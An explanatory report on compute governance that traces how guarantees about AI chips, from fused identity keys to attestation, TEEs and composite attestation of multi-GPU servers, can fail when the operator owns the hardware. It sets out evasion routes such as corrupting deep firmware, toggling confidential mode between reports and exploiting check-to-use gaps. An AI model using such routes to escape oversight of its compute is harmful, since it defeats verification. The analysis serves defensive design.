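# How guarantees about AI chips depend on the servers and data centers around them

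## What are the layers of an AI data center, and what is promised at each?

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the computing power needed to build and run it. Developers train the largest models in data centers with thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a government can find, count and withhold these chips far more easily than ideas or files. Ansari (2026) gives the standard reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: outsiders can detect training because it needs a physical site that draws a lot of power, states can deny chips to a buyer, and the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. Other inputs are less suitable for regulation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity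 has many uses besides AI, and that data and algorithms take up very little space.

Existing rules mostly rely on what developers report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking the reported figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

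A hardware guarantee is a claim about hardware or its use that someone other than the owner should be able to rely on. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Congress was negotiating into the annual defense bill in November 2026, would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether somebody has diverted them. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), defines the mechanism to include software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits. The guarantee could therefore come from a circuit or from a person checking serial numbers on site.

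In a simple example, an operator (the party that owns or runs the chips) has a server with two CPUs and eight GPUs, in a rack in a building it controls. The operator tells an inspecting party (a regulator, a foreign state or a treaty body) that over the past month this server ran one declared training job and nothing else. The operator is claiming both that the job ran as described and that no other job ran. Baker and colleagues treat verifying these two claims as separate goals, and observe that a cheater will target whichever goal has the weakest checks. The second claim looks harder to verify, since a genuine record of the declared job doesn't rule out another job that left no record.

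### From the die to the building

The die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the basic guarantee at this layer is identity. The manufacturer fuses keys into NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU, so that the chip can sign messages as itself. The die can also enforce a license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls some logic that the chip needs. It uses up an allowance as the chip works, and shuts that logic off when the allowance runs out unless a freshly signed license has arrived. By Ansari's figures, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and 10,000 blocks would take less than 1% of an H100, though Ansari suspects that the transistor budget gets tight once designers add defenses against voltage glitches and against attackers who read secrets from the power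 draw. A signature or license check of this kind doesn't show where the chip is or what the arithmetic was for.

The package surrounds the die and also holds the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. The guarantee at this layer is that model weights and training data in that memory stay secret. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves this memory unprotected and that its successor, the B100, encrypts it. The encryption protects anything stored in the memory, including a stolen model.

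The board holds the packages, their wiring and their power supply. At this level, designers want a meter that reliably counts how much computation a chip has done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that monitors it and signs claims about its use. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. A reliable meter on one GPU in the example would also miss any computation done on the other seven.

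At the server level, the inspecting party can ask for a record of a workload. Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, which are signed statements that particular code and data produced a particular model. A limited open-source version exists. The two CPUs feed the GPUs, which do the training, so a record of the example job has to draw on both kinds of chip. That record covers only one server, though, and frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators.

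Cables connect the servers, and an inspecting party could monitor them at the rack. Baker and colleagues suggest using network taps, which log a random sample of the traffic so that an analyst can compare it with what the declared job should produce. A tap records only the traffic on its own cable, so if the operator ran a small secret job entirely on the eight GPUs of the example server, a tap on the rack's outgoing cables would record little of it.

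A cluster is a set of servers with a network fast enough for them to work on one job, and people have proposed guaranteeing a limit on its size. One idea, which Ansari traces to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would keep chips from communicating at 1 gigabyte per second or more outside a pre-authorized group of chips, or pod. This would limit the size of each pod, but not how many pods an operator has or what several of them could do together over slow links.

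The last layer is the facility, which includes the building, its power feed, its doors and its staff. Sites already meter their power, so the readings could be used to check for AI training. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady draw of roughly 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can produce similar readings. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. The other guarantee at this level is location. The leading method times signals between a chip and known servers, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, rates it feasible with significant shortcomings.

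Mechanisms closer to the chip give more precise evidence, while those closer to the building level give broader evidence. According to Baker and colleagues, on-chip mechanisms give the most direct evidence of what a chip computes, which can only be inferred from outside the chip. (Their six "layers" are separate ways of checking compliance, from chip features to whistleblowers, rather than parts of a data center.) Ansari considers power monitoring and physical inspection available now, but says trustworthy on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and a further 4 years before enough of the world's chips would have the features.

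### How the server produces evidence

If the inspecting party asks for a record of the workload, the record's credibility depends on what happened when the operator switched the server on.

Each processor starts by running a small piece of code stored in read-only memory. Under secure boot, that code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and stops if the signature is wrong. The next piece does the same for whatever follows. The hardware vendor normally decides which firmware is signed, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to the inspecting party. Secure boot matters for the "nothing else" half of the operator's claim because, if the only system software that can run logs every job, it is hard to run a job without a log entry.

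Secure boot alone gives an outsider no evidence to check. For that the server needs attestation, a signed report by a device about its own identity, firmware and configuration. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document that supplies most of the vocabulary, gives the example of a device that starts in stages. The code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (a measurement is typically a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the code) and signs the result or puts it in protected storage. Then the bootloader runs and measures the operating system kernel. Because the bootloader's own measurement is secured before it runs, the bootloader cannot alter it.

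Nothing measures the read-only code. Every chain of this kind starts from a root of trust, a component that is assumed to be correct. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust*, a page from the US standards institute, much security software can be undermined by a flaw in any component beneath it, and building it on a highly reliable component may give stronger assurance. Under the ISO definition in AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, a root of trust must always behave as expected because nobody can detect when it doesn't.

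The server then sends its evidence, the signed measurements, to a verifier. The verifier compares them with reference values, the measurements acceptable firmware would give, and checks an endorsement in which the manufacturer vouches that the device can report securely. It issues a result, and the relying party, which in the example is the inspecting party, acts on it. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes. The device can collect the result from the verifier and present it to the relying party like a passport, or the relying party can take the raw evidence from the device and send it to the verifier for a background check.

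"Verifier" is a confusing term because it has two meanings. Baker and colleagues, like others in the policy literature, call the operator the "Prover" and the inspecting party the "Verifier". In engineering, the verifier is a service that compares values. It can report that the server started with approved firmware, but it has no reference value for checking whether the operator's declaration was complete.

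The evidence so far covers how the server started. To tie it to the training job, the operator would run the job in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. On the CPU side, this is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's operating system never holds. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends this isolation to the GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a machine much like the example. Encryption covers the link from CPU to GPU and the NVLink connections among the GPUs, and a remote party checks signed reports on the virtual machine and the GPU. In April 2026, Ansari still named the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation of TEEs for governance,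 but that limitation no longer applies within a single Blackwell server.

A TEE also benefits the operator, because it can let an outsider test a model without taking a copy. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, running confidential safety evaluations.

Even complete evidence establishes only simple facts. According to *Resourced Authority* (2026), attestation can establish which model ran in a sandbox and how much compute it used, but it can't tell anyone whether the output was harmful. The amount must be in a unit that hardware can meter, such as operations, tokens or running time.

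A guarantee's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the operator's claim, that means the read-only code and fused keys in two CPUs and eight GPUs, the firmware on all of them, the software that keeps the log, the kernel inside the virtual machine and, outside the building, the verifier's reference values and the manufacturer's signing keys. Only a few of these are needed to show that a GPU is genuine, but nearly all are needed to show that nothing else ran. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that ensuring the integrity of the whole base takes deep expertise, and concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. The industry doesn't really dispute this. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor works at NVIDIA, presents the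 technology as a set of capabilities whose benefits grow as customers integrate it more deeply.

### Tenants, hosts and owners

Companies developed confidential computing largely for the cloud. A tenant, such as a hospital, rents a machine from a host and wants to keep its records from the host's administrators, or from an intruder who has taken over the host's software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs, which is based on this cloud use. The attacker may control the boot firmware and the host operating system, and may intercept traffic between the CPU and GPU. The threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the memory, on the grounds that they are difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

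For the hospital, this is a reasonable limit. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) notes that deployments rely on trusted cloud providers for the physical security that the technology doesn't cover. It also notes that the attestation contains no information about who operates the machine, so the tenant cannot tell from the attestation alone whether the trusted provider is involved.

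In governance, the operator of the example server is both tenant and host, and its honesty is in question. It picks the workload, employs the technicians and has physical control of the hardware for as long as it likes. The encryption that hides a tenant's work from the host also hides it from the inspecting party, which has little to rely on besides the attestation. Ansari quotes a RAND report as saying that the features in today's high-end accelerators "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favors on-chip governance, concedes much the same about commercial products. Birkholz and colleagues, who work on internet standards, note that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises and distrust devices that others own, because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible.

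A server that stops reporting also means something different to an inspecting party than to a tenant. In NVIDIA's threat model, an attacker who controls the host can deny service at will, which for a tenant is an outage. For an inspecting party, the silent server may have crashed or may be running an undeclared job. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That seems right for an outright refusal, but it's less clear what to do about a machine that fails more often than its neighbors.

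Repairing security flaws is a further problem, because an operator with something to hide would prefer to keep them. A cloud host has every reason to patch a flaw it learns of, because its customers will leave otherwise. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. CNAS proposes that a security module block the chip until its owner installs the update, which helps with firmware flaws. A flaw in the silicon generally remains until someone replaces the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

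The protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari expects a firm that wants to avoid a reporting rule to mostly exploit firmware and loopholes. A state has laboratories that can edit individual circuits, but this work is slow and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Ansari therefore argues that tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterward that someone interfered, is a more realistic standard than tamper-proof hardware, which prevents the interference or disables itself. CNAS also prioritizes tamper evidence where inspectors can occasionally visit and examine the chips.

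## How does a failure at one layer reach the guarantees above it?

A guarantee depends on a component if a fault in that component could make the guarantee false while all the evidence for it still looked right. The operator's claim doesn't depend on the example server's power supply in this sense. If the power supply fails, the signed reports stop along with the training job, so the inspecting party can see that something went wrong. The claim does depend on the kernel inside the confidential virtual machine, because a corrupted kernel could run a second job and leave it out of a log that still looks complete.

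### What the example server depends on

The guarantee depends on some of these components because they are in the layers below it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs these layers in the H100 from experiments and patents. A small security processor on the GPU starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for a second processor, which manages the chip. A third processor appears to produce the attestation reports, using keys that trace back to an identity burned into the silicon. A fault in any of these could let altered firmware run while the report still looks genuine. The guarantee also depends on the CPUs' boot code and keys, the kernel and the logging program. Someone might change the software among these in memory after it has been checked.

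Of the components beside the GPU, the host CPU is the most important. The GPU's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and that virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. Anyone who compromises the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, even if the GPU hardware works as designed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites a dozen papers on flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that provide these virtual machines.

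The server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that controls power, firmware and remote access. NVIDIA treats this controller as hostile in its threat model, as it does the link between CPU and GPU. With encryption, secrecy no longer depends on the link, but it is harder to make the "nothing else" half of the operator's claim independent of the controller. The H100's confidential mode is a stored setting that takes effect at the next reset, so someone who controls resets and settings could in principle run the GPUs in ordinary mode for a night, and the reports from the sessions before and after would still be genuine.

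The network card matters less here because it handles data that software has already encrypted. A faulty card can do little more than delay or drop reports, which the inspecting party would notice. The guarantees would depend on the card if the inspecting party relied on the card's own traffic counts.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If a guarantee holds only when all of its parts hold, and the parts fail independently, the chance that it holds is the product of their individual chances. Five parts at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The ten processors in the example server would give about 60% at the same rate, before counting any software. For five parts to reach 95% overall, each would have to reach about 99%.

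Independence is a doubtful assumption. Eight GPUs of the same model run the same firmware, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all eight. If they always stand or fall together, they count as a single part, and their joint chance is 95% instead of 66%. For five parts at 95%, the true figure can be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how much their failures overlap. (Shared flaws do more damage elsewhere, because they can defeat a safeguard and its backup together.)

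The larger problem is that an operator who wants to cheat chooses which part fails. If the 95% accounts only for random breakdowns, the product is little help in predicting whether the operator will succeed. The product is more informative if 95% is our confidence that a part has no usable flaw, because it is then the chance that a very capable operator, free to practice on its own hardware, finds no usable flaw in any part.

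Even so, the product doesn't account for cost. Suppose four parts would each cost $10 million to defeat and the fifth would cost $5,000. The operator would pay the $5,000, so strengthening the other four achieves nothing. Likewise, with four parts at 99.9% and one at 80%, the guarantee is about 80%, and perfecting the four strong parts barely changes it. The product also doesn't account for time, and a part that was sound in the morning may not be sound by the afternoon.

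### Why the order of measurement matters

In a layered attestation, components in a machine's lower layers measure the ones above them, and a verifier judges the combined results. *Principles of Remote Attestation* (Coker et al., 2011) sets out five principles for designing such systems and describes a component to manage the measurements. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) notes that the earlier paper gives no advice on the order of the measurements, and shows that the order matters.

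In Rowe's example, a company network admits a computer only after a fresh virus scan. The scan could be wrong if someone had tampered with the virus checker, or with the kernel, which can hide an infected directory from the checker. So the computer has one component that measures the checker and another that measures the kernel. A root of trust measures both components at startup.

If the checker and the kernel are measured before the scan, an attacker who wants to hide malware by corrupting the checker has to do it between the checker's measurement and the scan, which may leave very little time. If the checker can be measured after the scan, the attacker can corrupt it weeks ahead, have it report a clean scan, and restore the original just before the measurement. The network receives the same good results in both cases. The attacker still has to restore the checker quickly, but Rowe suspects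 that this is easier than corrupting it quickly.

Rowe generalizes this with two relations between components. One component can measure another, or it can provide the context in which another runs, as the kernel does for the virus checker. A target's first-level dependencies are the components that measure it, along with their context. Its second-level dependencies are the components that measure the first-level ones, along with their context. Neither relation can be circular, so two processors that measured only each other wouldn't qualify, and every chain of measurements has to start at the root of trust. A machine measures from the bottom up if it measures all of a target's first-level dependencies before the target itself.

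Rowe's main theorem concerns a machine that measures from the bottom up and gets only good results, although the target is in fact corrupt. In that case one of two things must have happened:

- The attacker corrupted a first-level dependency after its own measurement.
- The attacker had already corrupted a second-level dependency, possibly long before.

Rowe calls this result "recent or deep". Because the corrupt target passed its check, its measurer, or something in the measurer's context, must have been corrupt at the time. That component had itself passed an earlier check. If it was uncorrupted then, the attacker corrupted it between the two checks, which is the recent case. If it was already corrupt, its own measurer or that measurer's context was corrupt too, which is the deep case.

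The proof assumes that a sound measurer in a sound context always detects a corrupt target. Rowe admits that real measurements are less reliable. A hash changes even when only a harmless detail changes, and a check that covers only part of a running program's data can miss a corruption. Rowe leaves detection probabilities to future work, so the theorem describes the best that any measuring scheme could do. The theorem also assumes that the root of trust is sound, an assumption that every chain of this kind relies on.

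The theorem doesn't show that either of the attacker's options is difficult. Rowe notes that it is most useful when deeper components are harder to corrupt, for example when the measurer sits outside the virtual machine and an attacker has to break out to reach it. That fits an attacker who comes in over the network. An operator who owns the server has physical access to the hardware from the start, so corrupting the deeper components may be the easier option. Rowe's scheme reports results using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that stores and signs measurements. Even certified hardware has failed at this level. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke Intel's TPM with a laptop in 2020.

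### Proving the order to someone else

The verifier can't observe the measurements as they happen, so it needs evidence of their order. A TPM keeps measurements in registers that software can add to but can't rewrite, and it signs their contents on request. If all the components share one register, a corrupted virus checker can write the whole expected sequence by itself. If each component has its own register, the signed report doesn't show which entry came first.

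Rowe therefore nests the reports. The TPM signs the lower layer's results, and the upper layer records that signed report before it adds its own results. Nesting proves only the order in which components recorded their results, so Rowe also assumes that sound components record only their latest measurement and measure again whenever something beneath them has been checked again. Rowe expects these rules to be hard to implement on ordinary operating systems.

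*Orchestrating Layered Attestations* (Ramsdell, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) presents Copland, a language that lets a verifier specify whether two measurements may run at the same time or must run in sequence. In a simple request, the verifier asks a machine to list its own software. In a stronger one, it asks for a better-protected part of the machine to measure the kernel before the software is listed, with a separate signature on each result. Ramsdell and colleagues proved, using a proof assistant, that any run following Copland's execution rules respects the order in the request, so an analyst can apply Rowe's theorem to it. The machine can also offer an older, stored result when a fresh one would take too much computation. The verifier may accept it, but doing so gives an attacker more time for the "recent" option.

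Evidence can also change on its way to the verifier. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) describes how to trace every component that handles a result and automatically add signatures to a Copland request to limit the opportunities for tampering. *Automated Trust Analysis for Layered Attestations* (2021) presents software for this kind of analysis, on the grounds that the dependencies in production systems can be too complex for human analysts.

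*Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to a gateway that rewrites and filters messages going from a high-security network to a less secure one. As the gateway starts, a TPM records measurements of the bootloader, startup files and security policies. The TPM makes a signing key available only if those measurements are correct, so a signature made with that key is evidence that the gateway started correctly. While the gateway is running, an attestation manager checks the kernel first, then the security policy, configuration files and programs, and signs the results.

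Thomas and colleagues also used a program to search a simplified model of the gateway for ways to corrupt it without detection. The program found three: corrupting the attestation manager, the kernel, or both. Rowe's theorem predicts this kind of result. Their attacks covered software and configuration but not hardware, so the experiment is weak evidence about an operator with physical access. They warn that the signing key is long-lived and hard to protect, and that its compromise would invalidate every result. They leave attestation across several machines, which a training cluster would need, to future work.

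### The gap between the check and the use

A measurement describes a component at one moment, but someone relies on it later, when the component may have changed. Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". Startup is an awkward dividing point between check and use. Thomas and colleagues found the transition from boot to normal running "messy", since there is no single moment when running begins.

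An AI training run can continue long after attestation has measured its software. Baker and colleagues consider workloads that occupy thousands of chips for several months, while the attestation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* is a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, say that existing GPU attestation gives no guarantees about what happens after loading.

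If the example server started on the first of the month, its launch measurement is 30 days old by the end of the month. Asking for a new report doesn't help much if the server puts a new signature on the old measurement. In Rowe's terms, nothing has checked the deep components since startup, so the operator has had the whole month to corrupt them.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for the gap between checks. The party checking the device picks a start time. The attacker wins by producing an acceptable report even though the device's program memory differed from the expected contents at some point between then and the report. Ordinary attestation fails this test because malware can run and then restore the original program before the next check.

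An obvious remedy is to check more often. On the small microcontrollers that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues study, measuring 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles. If the fastest malware can enter and leave in 1 million cycles, the gap between checks can't be longer than that. This leaves the device at most 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of its cycles for its actual work.

Checks should take less machine time for AI training, since a secret training job that runs for a fraction of a second accomplishes little. If, for illustration, a secret job needs at least an hour on the GPUs and a check takes ten seconds, checking every half hour would use about 0.6% of the machine's time. The timing would have to be unpredictable, and even then, as De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out, malware can detect an incoming request and erase itself before the measurement starts.

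One proposal is a small circuit that records when program memory last changed. Software can't alter the record, and every attestation includes it, so one attestation can cover the entire period since the last change. The circuit is cheap and adds no running time, but it relies on the chip running code only from a dedicated program memory, as very simple chips do. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs can execute code from any writable memory. A record covering all of that memory would have to update constantly during training.

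### Watching the program run

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes so that a verifier can check it against the paths the code allows. Lindenmeier and colleagues built what they describe as the first version to cover a CPU and a GPU together. Covering both matters because the CPU controls which program the GPU runs and with how many threads. If an attacker swaps one approved GPU program for another, each processor's record can look normal on its own. Separate checks on the CPU and GPU would miss two of the five classes of attack the researchers identify.

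The reported overheads are "moderate", but they were measured on a small board for robots and other embedded devices, running benchmarks and trained models. Nobody has shown how much overhead the method would add to a large training run. The method also assumes that the operating system, the drivers and NVIDIA's runtime software can be trusted, and in a data center the operator runs all of these.

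*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. Its design puts a protected monitor inside the application's own memory space, behind a barrier that the processor enforces. The device's usual launch check covers the monitor, which then inspects and loads the application. This avoids switching to a separate process for every check, which cuts the overhead by a factor of roughly 10 in one use and 50 in another. The design is for phones and similar devices, and it assumes an intact kernel. Both systems protect an honest owner whose application is attacked, which is a different problem from stopping an owner who wants to cheat.

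More detailed attestation at launch adds comparatively little overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a check of the individual application to the checks of the virtual machine and GPU, which lengthens the attestation by only about 1%. The inspecting party learns more precisely which program started, but not what it did afterward.

Baker and colleagues suggest gathering evidence throughout the run instead. The inspecting party could repeat random segments of the declared training on chips it trusts and check whether the results roughly match. If 5% of the segments were false, and repeating a false segment reliably exposed it, 60 random repeats would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run of 10,000 segments, that means repeating 0.6% of the work. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results that pass this test without doing the training, so the inspecting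 party would need further tests to detect fakes.

Repeating segments of the declared job tests whether it happened, but can't rule out a second job. To check for one, Baker and colleagues propose measuring the chips' power use and estimating their total computation. Hidden work might make the declared job run unusually slowly, or make the chips draw more power than the job needs. These methods don't rely on the AI chip to report on itself, but they do depend on sensors, tamper-resistant enclosures and a separate cluster that both sides can secure, and much of this equipment doesn't exist yet.

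## How can a verifier judge a server made of many attesting parts?

No component of the example server can report on all the others. The CPUs, each GPU and the network card start from their own read-only code and sign their own measurements, so the verifier receives separate reports and has to decide whether together they describe one sound server. Engineers call this composite attestation. Within a single device, each layer can measure the one above it, but the parts of a composite machine aren't layered this way, and a CPU generally can't measure a GPU's firmware for itself.

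From here on, the example server should produce ten reports: one for the CPU side, eight for the GPUs and one for a network card.

### From a fused secret to a signed report

Suppose the network card is a ConnectX-9, a recent NVIDIA model. Its identity comes from DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme defined in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). DICE gives a device an identity that depends on both the chip and its firmware.

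The manufacturer puts a secret random number in the chip. After every reset, a small engine runs first, and nothing else on the chip can read the secret. The engine hashes the first piece of firmware and computes

identifier = HMAC(device secret, H(first firmware))

Here H is a hash function, and HMAC is a standard way of mixing a secret with a message so nobody can recover the secret from the result. The engine then locks the secret until the next reset, erases any traces of it in memory, and starts the firmware, passing it the identifier. The firmware can do the same for the next layer. As Mihalcea explains in slides on the scheme, each layer in turn gets credentials derived from the original secret.

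If the operator installs altered firmware, the hash changes, and so do the identifier and every key derived from it. The altered firmware can't compute the old identifier because the engine has already locked the secret. A legitimate security patch also changes the identifier, so the verifier needs a way to tell that the new key belongs to a genuine card.

Certificates make that connection. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a ConnectX-9 card has a chain of six certificates. The first three come with the device's software image, and NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory at the factory. The card generates the last two each time it starts. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. The card signs its measurements with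 the sixth certificate's private key. A verifier that trusts the top of the chain can follow it down to that signature and see which firmware the card started with.

None of this includes the engine itself. The Trusted Computing Group lets a manufacturer update the engine through a secure process and recommends that the update leave the identifier unchanged. A verifier therefore can't tell from the identifier whether the engine is the original, and has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

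### Asking the card for its report

The server requests the card's report using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol from the standards body DMTF. According to NVIDIA, the requester is usually the host's baseboard management controller. The controller and the card first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. The controller then fetches the card's certificate chain and requests measurements, sending a nonce (a random number used only once). The card signs the measurements together with the nonce, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

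The requester also lists which measurements it wants signed in the interface from OpenBMC, an open-source project that writes firmware for these controllers. This could let an operator who controls the requester leave out an unfavorable measurement, so the verifier must check that every measurement it needs is included. DMTF describes SPDM as supplying the information for enforcing a security policy, without specifying the policy decisions.

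The verifier needs reference values to judge the measurements. NVIDIA publishes these for its network cards in CoRIM, a format that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is still drafting, and includes only the measurements that affect the device's security. NVIDIA is also the card's endorser, so a verdict on the card depends on trusting NVIDIA for both the reference values and the endorsement.

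### Who gathers the reports, and who judges them

The IETF architecture (Birkholz et al.) defines a composite device as one whose trustworthiness depends on an appraisal of all its sub-entities. Its example is a large network router with several slots, each of which produces its own evidence. Only the main slot, called the lead attester, can reach the verifier, so it collects the other slots' evidence and sends everything on. The lead attester also produces evidence about the layout of the whole device, which no other slot can supply.

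That passage leaves open whether every part signs its own evidence, and whether the lead attester judges the evidence or just relays it. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible answers into classes.

| Class | What the machine sends out | Who judges the components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One signed report, with hashes that the lead attester read from each component | The outside verifier |
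| 1 | Each component's own signed evidence, relayed unjudged | The outside verifier |
| 2 | Results in place of the components' evidence | A verifier inside the machine |
| 3B | Each component's evidence | Component verifiers that the outside verifier consults |
| 3P | Results that the machine collected beforehand | Component verifiers that the machine contacts |
| 4 | Evidence about one target from two attesting environments | The outside verifier |
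| 5 | A mixture of the above | Depends on the component |

Class 0 suits old computers, where the main processor could read a video card's memory directly. Modern connections such as PCIe, which links GPUs and network cards to CPUs, work more like a network, and the component's own firmware answers every request. Richardson and colleagues point out that untrustworthy firmware could send the lead attester false answers that match the expected values. The example server's GPUs therefore have to sign their own evidence.

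An inspecting party would probably prefer Class 1 or 3B, because it would receive the components' own signatures. In Class 2, a verifier on the operator's machine sends its conclusions instead. The machine can also attest to this inner verifier, which helps, but the verifier is still one more component that has to be correct.

In Class 4, two roots of trust report on the same thing. Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CCxTrust*, built a prototype that combines evidence from an AMD confidential virtual machine and a Trusted Platform Module. Any added safety depends on each side checking the other. Richardson and colleagues warn that an environment that signs the other's evidence without verifying it becomes a "signing fool".

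Their most useful distinction is between two jobs with French nicknames. "Verifier le petit" means examining each component's evidence, and "Verifier le grand" means examining how the components are arranged and related. They give the example of a car whose wheels are components. A car with only three wheels isn't trustworthy even if each wheel is perfect, while a car with five may be fine if the fifth is in the spare holder. Similarly, eight flawless GPU reports don't show that the server has exactly eight GPUs, or that all eight are in that server.

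The taxonomy is far from finished. Its security section is a placeholder, and two of its diagrams label the link between components "Binding=?".

### Designs from 2026

Richardson's taxonomy is an individual Internet-Draft from March 2026. Internet-Drafts are working papers that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and an individual draft is one that no IETF working group has adopted. Of the designs below, only the multi-verifier draft has been adopted by a working group, and none is a standard.

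Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, start from the observation that one verifier may not be able to judge a whole server. Components come from different vendors, some of whom don't want to reveal their reference values, and a data center's hardware keeps changing. They describe two basic ways to divide the work:

- **Hierarchy:** a lead verifier splits up the evidence, sends each part to a specialist verifier and combines the results.
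- **Cascade:** each verifier judges the part it knows and passes the evidence and results so far to the next, until the last one assembles the full result.

A compromised lead verifier can approve a bad machine even if every specialist did its job, so Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure. In a cascade, any compromised verifier can drop evidence or insert a false result. Deshpande and colleagues recommend that each verifier sign its results so that later ones can detect changes, but a signature doesn't help if the verifier that signed was compromised.

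Intel Trust Authority, a service that verifies confidential virtual machines using Intel's TDX technology, already uses a hierarchy of this kind. As Intel (2026) describes it, client software collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU driver and submits both together. Intel verifies the CPU evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's signed result and embeds that result in its own.

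The service also offers GPU-only attestation. Intel calls this incomplete because the GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine to establish trust in the GPU and to manage its data and computation. A GPU report can be correct even if the software instructing the GPU is unknown.

Someone still has to check the individual parts of a combined result. In Intel's sample output, the overall GPU result is "true", but the CPU section gives the platform's status as "OutOfDate" and lists six Intel security advisories. A policy based only on the GPU result would accept this server. The arrangement also depends on both companies' services being available, because Intel issues no result if NVIDIA's service is down. Intel's service can use a locally deployed GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

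Intel's client gathers the evidence, but no component of the server signs a statement that the parts belong together. Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), two from Microsoft and one from NVIDIA, propose such a statement in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, an individual draft from September. They write that attesting a whole server currently takes a separate exchange with each device, and that the verifier must work out from the replies how the machine fits together.

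In one design, the server's root of trust acts as lead attester and signs one token. The token contains the verifier's nonce, the lead attester's own measurements, and a hash of each device's evidence under a label such as "env.gpu.0" or "env.nic.0". The devices' full evidence accompanies the token unchanged. The verifier checks the lead attester's signature, recomputes every hash, and then checks each device's signature. All the devices must have signed the same nonce, or someone could combine a current platform report with an old GPU report.

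The software that collects the evidence is untrusted, which suits governance because the operator would be running it. Sun and colleagues assume that this software may drop, reorder or mislabel evidence, and they design the token so that the software can't forge any. If the software alters a device's report, the hash check or the check of the device's signature fails. Reordering has no effect because the verifier looks up evidence by label. If the software labels one device as another, the verifier notices only if it already knows which device belongs under which label.

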